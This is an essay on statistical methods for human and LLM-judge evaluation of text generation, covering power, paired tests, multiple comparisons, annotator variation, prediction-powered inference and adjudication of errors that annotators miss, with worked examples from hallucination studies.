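Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. With 100 separate outputs per system and 40 hallucinations in the baseline, the critic would need 26 or fewer for a significant result, a difference of at least 14 points. If its true advantage is ten points, every significant result in its favour would exaggerate that advantage. Since researchers prefer to publish significant results, readers will see these exaggerated results more often than the others.

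Card and colleagues found the same problem with rating scales. They estimated from several large datasets how much ratings vary across annotators and texts, then simulated experiments. The most common design, with three annotators rating 100 items, had too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a seven-point scale, that is 1.2 points, a large gap between two good systems.

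### Comparing the systems input by input

The calculation above does not account for both systems having written about the same 100 inputs. An input with seven facts is harder for both systems than an input with one, so much of the chance variation in which inputs were sampled affects them equally. Bowyer and colleagues recommend paired comparisons for this reason. When the systems tend to do well or badly on the same inputs, comparing them input by input cancels out the shared difficulty and makes the estimated difference more precise.

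McNemar's test does this for yes/no answers. It ignores every input on which the two systems got the same flag and looks only at those where they differ. If *b* is the number of inputs where only the baseline hallucinated and *c* the number where only the critic did, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and it has to reach 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. From the published rates we know that *b* − *c* is 10, but Lango and Dušek don't print *b* and *c* themselves. The result depends on them:

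| Inputs where the systems differ | Only the baseline hallucinates | Only the critic hallucinates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.025 |
| 26 | 18 | 8 | 0.0499 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 46 | 28 | 18 | 0.14 |

The difference is significant if the systems differ on at most 26 inputs. The last row is what we would expect if the two systems hallucinated independently, in which case pairing has no benefit.

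The true number is probably well below 46, because the critic left about a third of the baseline's texts unchanged, and identical texts should get identical flags. If hallucinations were equally common in changed and unchanged texts, and a hallucination in the old version of a changed text made one in the new version no more likely, the systems would differ on about 30 inputs. But a difficult input probably causes hallucinations in both versions, which would lower the number further, so 26 or fewer is quite possible. The critic's improvement may well be significant, and counting the inputs on which the systems differ would quickly show whether it is.

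The exact limit also depends on the version of the test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulations to compare methods for samples of fewer than 100 and recommends the "mid-p" version of McNemar's test, which calculates the probabilities directly instead of approximating them. With that version, the limit is 24 inputs.

The published counts in the 2025 study allow one paired comparison, between Llama and the rule-based programs. Annotators found major hallucinations in five of Llama's outputs and none of the programs', so the systems differ on exactly five inputs, and Llama did worse on all five. The mid-p version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03, and the older, more cautious exact version gives 0.06. The evidence that the programs have fewer major hallucinations than Llama is therefore borderline. For minor hallucinations, which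 annotators found in seven of Llama's outputs and none of the programs', both p-values are below 0.02.

### No hallucinations in 100 outputs

A count of zero seems more conclusive than it is. If a system hallucinates in a share *r* of its outputs, a random sample of 100 contains no hallucination with probability (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰:

| True hallucination rate | Chance of finding none in 100 outputs |
|---|---|
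| 0.5% | 61% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

None of the hundred outputs had a minor or major hallucination, which is compatible at the usual 5% level with a true rate of up to about 3% for both kinds together. In general, after *n* outputs without an error, the upper limit is about 3/*n*. The Wilson interval reaches 3.7% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

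The automatic judge's figure of 2.9% for the whole test set is just within this limit. At that rate, 100 random outputs would contain no hallucinations about one time in 20, so the human and automatic results are barely compatible. Annotators would need to check about 300 outputs and find no hallucinations to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Small samples are also weak evidence that two systems are equal. The 2025 paper summarises the automatic and human results as showing only slight fluency penalties for the rule-based approach, and the annotators found 19 disfluent outputs from that approach and 22 from Llama. If the two sets of outputs are treated as separate samples, these counts are compatible with the rule-based approach having a disfluency rate anywhere from 14 percentage points lower than Llama's to 8 points higher.

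### Testing the average ranks

Friedman's test examines whether average ranks, which ran from 3.38 to 3.61 in 2023, vary more than they would if annotators ranked at random. For *n* inputs and *k* systems, the statistic is

12*n* / (*k*(*k* + 1)) × the sum of (average rank − (*k* + 1)/2)²

With 100 inputs and six systems, this is 28.57 × 0.0355, or about 1.0, which is below the significance threshold of 11.07. Random rankings without ties would give 5 on average, so 1.0 is low even for six equally good systems, possibly because so many outputs tied.

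This calculation does not correct for ties, and correcting for them would raise the statistic. If three of the six outputs tied on every input, the corrected value would be 1.1, and if five tied, about 2.4. To reach 11.07, all six outputs would have to tie on about 91 of the 100 inputs. Two of the critics changed 73% of the baseline's texts, so that many ties would require annotators to rate many different texts as equally good. The conclusion seems safe even without the exact number of ties.

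Researchers often follow Friedman's test with the Nemenyi test, which calculates how far apart two average ranks must be to differ significantly, allowing for comparisons between all pairs. For six systems and 100 inputs, this critical difference is about 0.75. The largest gap, between the baseline and the best-ranked critic, is 0.23. A gap of that size would need more than 1,000 inputs to reach significance, although ties would reduce the number somewhat. Even if this had been the only planned comparison, the p-value would be about 0.4.

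The ranks therefore give no good evidence that readers prefer any critic's texts to the baseline's, but they don't show that readers are indifferent either. The number of inputs on which annotators preferred each of the two texts would allow a more sensitive test, as *b* and *c* would for the flags.

### Many comparisons and small groups

Comparing five critics with the baseline on five kinds of error gives 25 comparisons. If none of the critics had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The real chance is lower because the critics' outputs resemble each other, but still far above 5%.

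The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 25 comparisons, a p-value would have to be below 0.002. The critic could achieve that only in the first row of the McNemar table. Less strict methods start with the smallest p-value and relax the threshold step by step. Arawjo recommends one of these, Shaffer's procedure, for comparing three or more systems.

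Deciding beforehand which comparison matters is better still. Lango and Dušek built their critics to reduce hallucinations, so a reader can reasonably treat major hallucinations as the main question and the other four flags as checks for side effects. That leaves five comparisons. Three critics have almost the same result (29, 29 and 30%), but this is weaker evidence than three independent successes would be, because all three are compared with the same baseline sample. If the baseline happened to do unusually badly on these 100 inputs, every critic looks better than it is.

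Arawjo uses an example to show that a small sample can't support many comparisons. A student writes eight prompts for a small language model that sorts customer requests, and tests each on the same 20 requests. Arawjo had results for 120 requests, so he drew thousands of samples of 20 to see what the student would conclude. Picking the prompt with the highest score gave the wrong one 43% of the time. An analysis of all 28 pairs, corrected for multiple comparisons, ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the samples. With 80 requests, it did so in 97%.

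Subgroups have a similar problem, because Lango and Dušek don't say how many inputs were used to calculate the best-ranked critic's larger reductions in hallucinations on longer inputs (15.3 points for at least three facts, 20 points for at least five). A 15.3-point reduction needs at least 59 inputs, with nine fewer outputs containing hallucinations. The 20-point reduction could be four outputs in 20 or five in 25. If it was four, the exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of at least 0.125, even if the critic had never added a hallucination.

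The gap of 0.53 in average rank on inputs with at least five facts is just as uncertain. It would need about 96 such inputs, nearly the whole sample, to be significant if we treat it as a single planned comparison and ignore ties. The critic may well help more with longer texts, but there are too few human annotations to confirm it.

Readers need the counts behind percentages. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, major hallucinations in 25 clinical notes fell from four to one, which is a 75% reduction but a difference of three errors.

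### Annotators are a sample too

All the tests so far treat the choice of inputs as the only source of chance. But the researchers also chose the annotators, and other annotators might have preferred different systems. Steen and Markert simulated what happens when the analysis ignores this.

They used their real ratings of summaries to estimate how much annotators differ in strictness and in which systems they favour. Then they generated artificial ratings in which all systems were equally good on average. They simulated 2,000 studies for each design, each with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. An ordinary test at the 5% level should have found a difference in about 5% of these studies, but it found one in about 40% when the same three annotators judged every summary.

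The reason is that each annotator's taste counts a hundred times. Suppose two of the three like short sentences. A system that writes short sentences will win on document after document, and the test will treat two people's taste as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. Adding documents makes the false result look even more certain. Steen and Markert's own design with 60 annotators reduced the problem but still gave about 8% false positives. The rate fell to 5% only when each annotator judged only one document and the researchers averaged each document's ratings.

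A mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating several influences on each judgement at once:

- how good the system is overall, which is what the researchers want to know
- how strict the annotator is, and how much this annotator favours or dislikes each system
- how hard the document is, and how well each system happens to cope with it

The model treats the annotators and documents as random draws from larger groups. Its estimate of the difference between two systems gets less certain the more the annotators disagree about that difference, because the next annotator might see no difference at all.

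For example, suppose five annotators judge 20 inputs each and together find ten fewer hallucinations with a critic than without. If each of them finds two fewer, the result doesn't depend on who took part. If the five differences are 8, 3, 1, −1 and −1, the total is the same, but most of it comes from one person (or that person's inputs). A test that pools the 100 inputs doesn't distinguish between these cases.

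The Prague study had five annotators, and readers don't know which case it resembles. A very cautious analysis would reduce each annotator's judgements to a single verdict on whether the critic or the baseline did better. Even if all five favoured the critic, the p-value would be 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.06. This is probably too cautious for hallucinations, because annotators check them against data, so taste matters less than it does for coherence. The concern is more serious for disfluencies and overall ranks. Publishing an anonymous annotator number with each judgement would let others fit a mixed-effects model, although five people are few for estimating how much annotators vary.

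### More inputs or more annotators per input

Researchers who can afford 300 judgements per system could have three people judge each of 100 outputs, or one person judge each of 300. Steen and Markert compared such designs and found that spreading the judgements over more documents always gave more statistical power for comparing systems, especially when the total was small. A second judgement of the same summary makes the score for that summary more reliable, but judging a new summary also adds information about the system. Power fell sharply when only a few people did all the judging, so researchers should spread the judgements over more annotators as well as more documents.

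Card and colleagues recommend more annotators per item, but they were adding judgements to a fixed set of items. This doesn't contradict Steen and Markert's advice, which assumes that the total number of judgements stays the same. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a mathematical result that also favours labelling more items over labelling the same ones repeatedly, but only when the budget is large enough and under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons.

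*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) describes a competition for systems that answer questions with cited documents. Each sentence of an answer could cite up to 20 passages, and checking them all was too expensive. The organisers had annotators check only the first passage cited for each sentence so that they could cover more topics.

Spreading judgements over many items is the wrong choice for studying disagreement, because the distribution of opinions on one item is hard to estimate from one or two people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates evaluations with a fixed total number of responses. One measure it uses is how far two distributions of answers differ. With 1,000 responses, this measure detected a difference between systems when each item had 40 or 100 responses, which leaves only 25 or 10 items.

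A study also can't measure agreement if only one annotator judges each output. The Prague design is a sensible compromise, with one annotator for most outputs and a second for 60 of them. It would have been stronger with 20 annotators judging five inputs each.

### When a small sample is enough

A hundred outputs per system are enough to detect large differences. Even without pairing, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in error rate from 40% to about 22%. The gap between BART's 40 major hallucinations and the rule-based programs' zero is much larger than that.

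Small samples are also useful for finding which kinds of error exist. An error that affects 3% of outputs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100, so a developer who reads them all will probably notice it. Estimating its rate takes many more outputs, but the developer can often start fixing it after seeing one example.

Finally, human annotations rarely stand alone. In 2023, Lango and Dušek also ran Dušek and Kasner's checker for hallucinations and omissions over the whole test set. The table sets its scores beside the annotators' rates:

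| System | Texts that passed the automatic check | Major hallucinations found by annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.1% | 40% |
| Critic: random wrong words | 85.5% | 30% |
| Critic: random words and whole sentences | 86.8% | 29% |
| Critic: general model's guesses | 85.9% | 29% |
| Critic: baseline's own guesses | 83.4% | 37% |
| Critic: whole texts by the baseline | 83.9% | 37% |

The checker favoured the same three critics as the annotators, and two of the three improvements were significant. The critics might score well because the checker misses some of their errors, and a small human sample is a useful test of that. Neither result would be very convincing alone, but together they make it likely that these critics really reduce hallucinations.

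### Choosing which outputs to annotate

Random samples contain many inputs that all systems handle equally well, and these help little in ranking the systems. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025) used past evaluations to test several ways of picking more informative inputs before annotation starts. The table shows how much data each method needed to rank the systems as accurately as a random sample.

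| How researchers choose the inputs | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Lowest average automatic scores | 85% | 74% |
| Automatic scores that vary most between systems | 81% | 83% |
| Outputs that differ most from each other | 77% | 89% |
| Automatic scores that rank the systems as the whole test set does | 71% | 71% |

Choosing the hardest inputs is less attractive than it looks in the table, because annotators tend to need more time for them. Methods that use automatic scores also inherit the weaknesses of those scores. If a metric can't detect a certain kind of error, the method won't select the inputs where that error occurs, and the annotators can't report it. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Choosing outputs that differ from each other partly avoids it, since this method doesn't need a judgement of quality.

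Selected inputs can show which system is better, but their error rates no longer describe the test set. In a comparison like the one between the baseline and a critic, annotators could judge only inputs where the critic changed something, and the researchers could multiply the difference in error rates by the share of changed texts to get the overall difference. If the critic changes 66% of texts and lowers the error rate on those by 15 points, the overall reduction is 10 points. A hundred changed texts would give as much information about the difference as 150 random ones.

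### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A language model can check the whole test set for errors at little cost, but its mistakes may favour one system. In the 2025 Prague results, the automatic judge found omissions in 52.6% of BART's texts, while the annotators found them in 25% of the BART texts they sampled. For Llama, the figures were 8% and 6%. The judge and the annotators answered slightly different questions on different numbers of texts, but the discrepancy for BART is too large to be due to chance.

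Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error and correct for it. In its simplest form:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the outputs that people labelled)

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 1,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 100 and flag 30, while the judge flags 24 of the same 100. The judge seems to undercount by six percentage points, so adding six to its 20% gives a corrected rate of 26%. This correction works whether the judge flags too many or too few outputs, as long as the labelled sample is random.

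How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's answers follow the human ones. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that the combination is worth:

effective labels = *n* / (1 − *ρ*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of human labels for each system, *N* the number of outputs that the judge has checked, and *ρ* the correlation between judge and humans. For 100 human labels and 1,000 outputs:

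| *ρ*² | Effective human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 217 |
| 0.8 | 357 |

If a judge agreed with the Prague annotators about major hallucinations as well as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.68), *ρ*² would be about 0.46 and 100 labels would be as informative as about 171. That is useful, but detecting a ten-point difference between separate samples takes 356 labels, and only a nearly perfect judge would make 100 labels that informative. For disfluencies, where the annotators' kappa was 0.07, a judge that matched their agreement would add nothing. The method also can't improve on a count of zero, because the correlation can't be estimated when the annotators have flagged no hallucinations.

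Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per system and considers a judge worth using once *ρ*² reaches about 0.4. Researchers must not adjust the judge's instructions using the same labels, because they would then underestimate its errors. For paired comparisons, people should label every system's outputs for the same inputs.

Skipping the correction risks false findings even when the judge seems reliable. In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes/no answers, a strongly biased judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human annotators, yet tests on its uncorrected answers found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. Agreement is an average over all outputs, so it can be high even when the judge consistently favors one system.

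Researchers are extending the method to more kinds of evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search results, where people judge individual documents but the score is for the whole list. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a language model's answers to help choose which items people check next. Its intervals stay valid even if researchers look at the results along the way and stop early. A team could therefore start with 50 annotated outputs and continue only if the answer is still unclear.

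## Errors that expert annotators miss

Two annotators can agree because they both overlooked the same wrong date, so high agreement doesn't show that their labels are correct. Any calculation that treats the labels as the truth carries over their mistakes. If annotators miss a fifth of the errors, for example, an error rate corrected by prediction-powered inference will be about a fifth too low.

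To find errors that annotators missed, researchers can have the same annotators reread the texts, ask other people to check them, or use a language model to suggest errors. Someone must then decide which suspected errors are real, a step researchers call adjudication.

### Reading the same text twice

In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), 18 professional translators marked errors in news translations, then revised finished annotations without being told who had made them. Those who received their own annotations deleted about 10% of their marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese-to-English translations and 41% for English-to-German. Between a quarter and a third of the errors in their final versions were therefore missing from their first versions.

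After the revision, translators also agreed better with colleagues whose marks they had never seen. The overlap between their marks, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese and from 0.32 to 0.39 for German. Arbitrary additions would be unlikely to raise the overlap, although more marks also make accidental overlap more likely. Some of the additions could still be trivial, because people who have to review a text may feel obliged to find something.

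### Medical answers from chatbots

A much larger share of errors escaped the annotators in a study of medical advice. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, and split them into passages at the line breaks. The first readers were eight medical professionals, six students in medical training and six AI researchers. At least two of them read each of 1,741 passages that made a factual claim. Their chance-corrected agreement on whether a passage contained an error was only 0.15. They disagreed about 402 passages and agreed on 1,339, of which they judged only six to contain an error.

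Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 check the passages and sent 834 to adjudication:

| Reason for adjudication | Passages |
|---|---|
| First readers disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| A chatbot had instructions to insert an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First readers found an error that GPT-5 did not report | 8 |

Two groups of adjudicators, recruited online, judged all of these passages. The 21 general practitioners relied on what they already knew, while the 156 fact checkers had to look for a trustworthy source. The doctors found errors in 692 passages (83%) and the fact checkers in 596 (71%). The next table compares the doctors' verdicts with the earlier ones.

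| | First reader and doctor | GPT-5 and doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Both saw an error | 14.0% | 63.6% |
| Neither saw an error | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Only the doctor saw an error | 70.3% | 20.7% |
| Only the first reader or GPT-5 reported an error | 2.6% | 7.4% |

In about 70% of the comparisons, the first reader had accepted a passage that a doctor considered wrong. GPT-5 did better but also missed errors, some of which the first readers had caught.

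When Cecil and Freedman included the passages on which everyone had agreed, they found that a single first reader had caught 21% of the errors by the doctors' standard, while GPT-5 had caught 71%. This comparison favours GPT-5, because the passages shown to the doctors were chosen partly from its reports. In new runs that did not affect the selection, GPT-5 typically found 67% of the errors and Gemini 3.5 Flash 59%, still about three times as many as a first reader.

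A developer who tested GPT-5 as an error detector against only the first readers' labels would have rejected a useful tool. Only 2% of its reports were correct when judged by the passages on which those readers agreed, compared with 90% after the doctors' adjudication.

The adjudicators often disagreed too. Two doctors judged 114 of the passages and gave the same verdict on 81%, but they found errors in almost all of them, so chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, and their alpha was 0.05. At least one doctor accepted 24 of these passages, and both accepted only two. When two fact checkers judged the same passage, they agreed 67% of the time, with an alpha of about 0.15.

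Cecil and Freedman repeated the procedure on part of MedExpert, a collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that experts had already annotated. Doctors confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only GPT-5 had reported (78%), and 32 of the 59 that only the original experts had marked (54%). The original experts had looked mainly for errors that could harm a patient, so some of the 51 were probably outside their task.

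### How many of the missed errors were real

The 70% figure comes from a selection of suspicious passages. In just over half of the 834 passages, no first reader had seen an error, so any error a doctor confirmed there counted as a miss for all of that passage's first readers. The 21% detection rate is more informative because it covers a wider set, but it assumes that a passage is correct if neither the first readers nor GPT-5 objected to it. If all of them missed some errors, the true rate is even lower.

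The adjudicators also knew that somebody had objected to each passage, which may have made them look harder for faults. Cecil and Freedman could have measured this effect by mixing in passages that nobody had questioned.

A fluent explanation can also sway an adjudicator. The doctors judged each passage before and after reading comments by the first readers and GPT-5, without knowing which came from a machine. They saw an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and 85% after. Some were right to change their minds. One doctor accepted a chatbot's claim that ulcerative colitis causes greasy stools, then read GPT-5's comment that the disease usually doesn't have that effect.

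But the question after the comments told the doctors that previous reviewers had researched the passage, and it asked for a verdict "assuming the comments are correct". The answers therefore show only that a comment would describe an error if it were true. The 65% is better evidence, although the comments may have influenced it because the doctors could go back and change their first answers.

Riley and colleagues tested whether reviewers trust existing marks too much. They added false marks at random places in one document per language pair and labelled each a major error. Translators left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese and 25% for German. One translator kept 79%, while the median translator kept 9% for Chinese and 14% for German. The marks came without explanations, and plausible explanations would probably have persuaded more translators.

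Some of the disagreement between first readers and doctors comes from different instructions. The first readers didn't have to verify references, while the doctors' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. In about a fifth of the passages that the doctors considered wrong, at least one comment was about a citation.

Despite these reservations, the first readers clearly missed many errors, but their detection rate would be a poor estimate for the Prague annotators. A passage of medical advice can contain several claims, each of which may need a search, whereas a WebNLG annotator only has to check a short list of facts. Even in the much longer basketball reports, each annotator found over 80% of the confirmed errors.

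The 2023 agreement check gives a rough idea of how many major hallucinations the Prague annotators might have missed. If all their disagreements were oversights, and each person overlooked errors independently, an annotator would have found about 79% of these hallucinations. The baseline's true rate would then be about 51% instead of the published 40%. If all the disagreements were false alarms, the true rate would be about 33%. Lango and Dušek don't report adjudicating the disagreements, so readers can't tell which estimate is closer.

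### When adjudicators see the machine's reasons

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with older human labels of whether news articles supported their summaries. The labels covered 1,835 summaries in two datasets, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each model gave a reason for its verdict and quoted any unsupported words. At least one model disagreed with the label on 41 summaries in QAGS-C and 242 in SummEval. Two of the researchers reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242, and they could see the old label and the models' reasons while doing so.

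When both models contradicted the old label, the adjudicators mostly sided with the models, in 15 of 21 cases for QAGS-C (71%) and 55 of 63 for SummEval (87%). A different pattern appears when all 141 disputes are divided by who had reported the hallucination:

| Dispute | Cases | Adjudicators rejected the old label |
|---|---|---|
| A model reported a hallucination, the old label did not | 78 | 72 (92%) |
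| The old label reported a hallucination, a model did not | 63 | 28 (44%) |

The adjudicators accepted nearly every hallucination that a model reported, but when a model found nothing wrong with a summary that people had faulted, they usually kept the human label. They seem to have favoured reports of errors more than they favoured the models. The reported errors may often have been real, as most of the disputed errors in the basketball reports were, but the adjudicators may also have accepted them too readily. They used their own definitions of hallucination, and if they couldn't agree after discussion, they settled the label by a majority vote in which each model had a vote.

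Atasoy and colleagues could have reduced this influence by hiding the earlier verdicts, as Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* They compared the labels of 160 texts from each of four datasets with the combined verdict of four language models. When a label and the models disagreed, two of the researchers judged the text without seeing either verdict. They found that 6 to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The rate was 17% in Maynez and colleagues' collection of BBC summaries.

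Based on the published rates, Nahum and colleagues' adjudicators sided with the models in about 46% of the disputes, compared with 71% of the 141 disputes in the study by Atasoy and colleagues. Whether adjudicators saw the models' reasons may explain part of this gap, but so may the choice of models, since Nahum and colleagues used older ones, two of them small. When the models were more than 95% confident, they were right in over two thirds of the disputes. An experiment that showed the reasons to only half the adjudicators could separate the two explanations.

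Hiding the labels doesn't correct any errors that the models and the old labels shared, because neither study rechecked the texts on which they agreed. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, a correction could therefore only raise the measured accuracy of the four combined models. With the new labels, GPT-4, one of the four, rose from third to first among nine models, while a fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 model fell from second to eighth. The new ranking may be more accurate, but the procedure favoured the models that had helped choose which labels to question.

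Developers of medical tests face the same difficulty. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one, and used a third test on samples where the two conflicted. The third test supported the new one in 55 of 86 conflicts. The researchers still left every original result unchanged, because a third test run only on disputed samples doesn't establish which result was correct. People who relabel text could likewise report the original and adjudicated results side by side.

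### Errors that depend on the criterion

An annotator who seems to have missed an error may have applied a different definition. Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the definition matters on 900 answers to general-knowledge questions, each with a short reference answer. For example, the reference answer to "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" might be "Shakespeare". The answer "Shakespeare, around 1600" then counts as a hallucination if the reference has to support everything in it, but not if only false claims count.

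One person labelled all 900 answers for false claims, and language models then judged the same answers under each definition. This table counts their departures from the human labels:

| Judge | Instruction | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Reference must support everything | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Only false claims count | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | Reference must support everything | 255 | 15 |
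| GPT-5 mini | Only false claims count | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Reference must support everything | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only false claims count | 54 | 58 |

GPT-5.4 raised five times as many false alarms under the first instruction, although the answers were the same. Deleting the additional details from a set of answers reduced the false-alarm rate under this instruction from 52.9% to 23.2%, which supports the explanation that true additions caused many of the false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed much less, so researchers can't assume that two capable judges will interpret an instruction the same way.

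The instruction that produced so many false alarms here would be right for WebNLG. A reviewer who looked only for false claims might think an annotator was wrong to flag the mention of the A-Rosa Luna's trips on the Rhône. Adjudicators need to know which definition of an error the first annotators used before they count missed errors.

### Who counts as an expert

The Prague annotators are specialists in text generation who can check a sentence against a list of facts, but they usually can't tell whether the list is true. If DBpedia gave the wrong birth year for John E Blaha, every system that copied it would still pass the check. This is fair to the systems, but it means a low hallucination rate doesn't show that readers would get correct information.

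Checking whether medical advice is true requires skills that a medical qualification alone doesn't guarantee. Among Cecil and Freedman's first readers, the medical professionals found only 12% of the errors by the doctors' standard, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The groups read different passages, so the order isn't certain. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory, so looking things up may have mattered more than training.

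Adjudicators with different kinds of expertise can also disagree about what counts as evidence. One chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness. A fact checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of this, and called it a fabrication, but a doctor considered it a possible complication. The fact checker's search doesn't settle the question, because a hospital's list of common symptoms may well leave out rare ones, but the doctor gave no source.

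Adjudicators may disagree about the facts even when they agree on a label and are counted as a match in the agreement statistics. A chatbot advised that patients with cystic fibrosis typically need 200 to 300% of the usual calories, and both adjudicators, a fact checker and a doctor, flagged the passage. The fact checker had found a hospital guide that recommended 30 to 50% more calories for many teenagers. The doctor thought many children do need two to three times the usual amount, but agreed with other objections to the passage.

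Researchers often select crowdworkers who agree with one another, assuming these workers will also be right. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers with questions about summaries and a longer trial task, and 12 passed both. Eight of these then completed a third task, in which they rated how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for workers who had not gone through the selection.

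Zhang and colleagues compared the selected workers' median ratings with those of experts on 50 of the questions. The correlation was 0.03, which suggests that the workers hardly agreed with the experts, although they agreed fairly well with one another. The 95% interval runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to establish that the workers were wrong. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96).

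Experts' judgments aren't always a reliable standard either. When three researchers in text generation did the trial task, which asked how well summaries captured the most important information, they agreed with each other less than the selected workers did. Importance is partly a matter of opinion. Researchers should test annotators on whether one text contains the information in another, which more often has a right answer, and use examples where they have established that answer.

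### Did BART omit facts in 25% or 53% of its texts?

Lango and Dušek (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to judge the full test set, while people judged 100 outputs per system. The gap between Llama's and the human annotators' omission rates for BART is too large to be due to chance. The rates are much closer for the other two systems. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System | Unsupported facts: judge | Major hallucinations: people | Minor hallucinations: people | Omissions: judge | Omissions: people |
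|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 51.0 | 40 | 22 | 52.6 | 25 |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 4.4 | 5 | 7 | 8.0 | 6 |
| Rule-based programs | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 11.1 | 6 |

The judge's rate of unsupported facts for BART is compatible with the human results, because annotators found a major or minor hallucination in between 40 and 62% of the sampled outputs. Only the omission rates are far apart, probably because the judge counted a wrong value as both an omission and an unsupported fact. BART's texts contain many wrong values, unlike the other systems' texts.

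The judge's results on other data support this explanation. On each of the four WebNLG-style test sets that Lango and Dušek used, the judge reported unsupported facts and omissions in BART's texts at rates within two percentage points of each other. We would expect this if the judge usually answered yes to both questions about the same texts. Lango and Dušek don't publish the individual answers, which would confirm or refute the explanation.

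There are other reasons to distrust the judge, Llama 3.3. Its instructions for omissions were contradictory. It was told to look for missing facts, then to identify only errors of fluency, and then to ignore fluency. Llama 3.3 was also one of the systems under evaluation. And while the agents were writing the rule-based programs, it had approved or rejected the programs' test outputs. The agents revised the programs to satisfy it, which gave them an advantage that BART did not have.

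The plausibility of a text may also have affected how the judge rated its grammar. One test set contained true facts, and another contained the same facts with the names switched. The judge accepted the grammar of 73% of the rule-based programs' texts about the true facts, but only 52% of those about the switched ones. The same programs generated both sets of texts, so the grammar shouldn't have differed that much, although unusual combinations of names may have made some sentences awkward.

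The human rate may also be wrong. It probably comes from the 2023 annotations, and an annotator who reads hundreds of texts can easily overlook a missing fact. But carelessness alone wouldn't explain the whole gap between the human rate and the judge's. If the judge's rate were correct, annotators would have missed more than half of the omissions. Two people who each missed that many independently would have a kappa of about 0.30, but the kappa in the 2023 check was 0.88. The annotators would have had to overlook mostly the same omissions or share a narrower definition of an omission.

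An older automatic result makes the judge's rate look even less plausible. The checker that Lango and Dušek used in 2023 classified 84.1% of the texts from the baseline, BART, as free of both hallucinations and omissions, so it found omissions in at most 16%. BART's matching scores suggest that its texts were the same in both studies. If so, the judge found omissions in 53% of the same texts, and the human figure lies between the two automatic rates.

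Adjudicating the 100 sampled outputs would narrow this down. Reviewers would need a written rule for what counts as a wrong value and should not see the earlier answers. They should check the outputs where the annotators and the judge disagree, and a random sample of the rest. Comparing an output with its list of facts takes a minute or two, so two people could finish in an afternoon.
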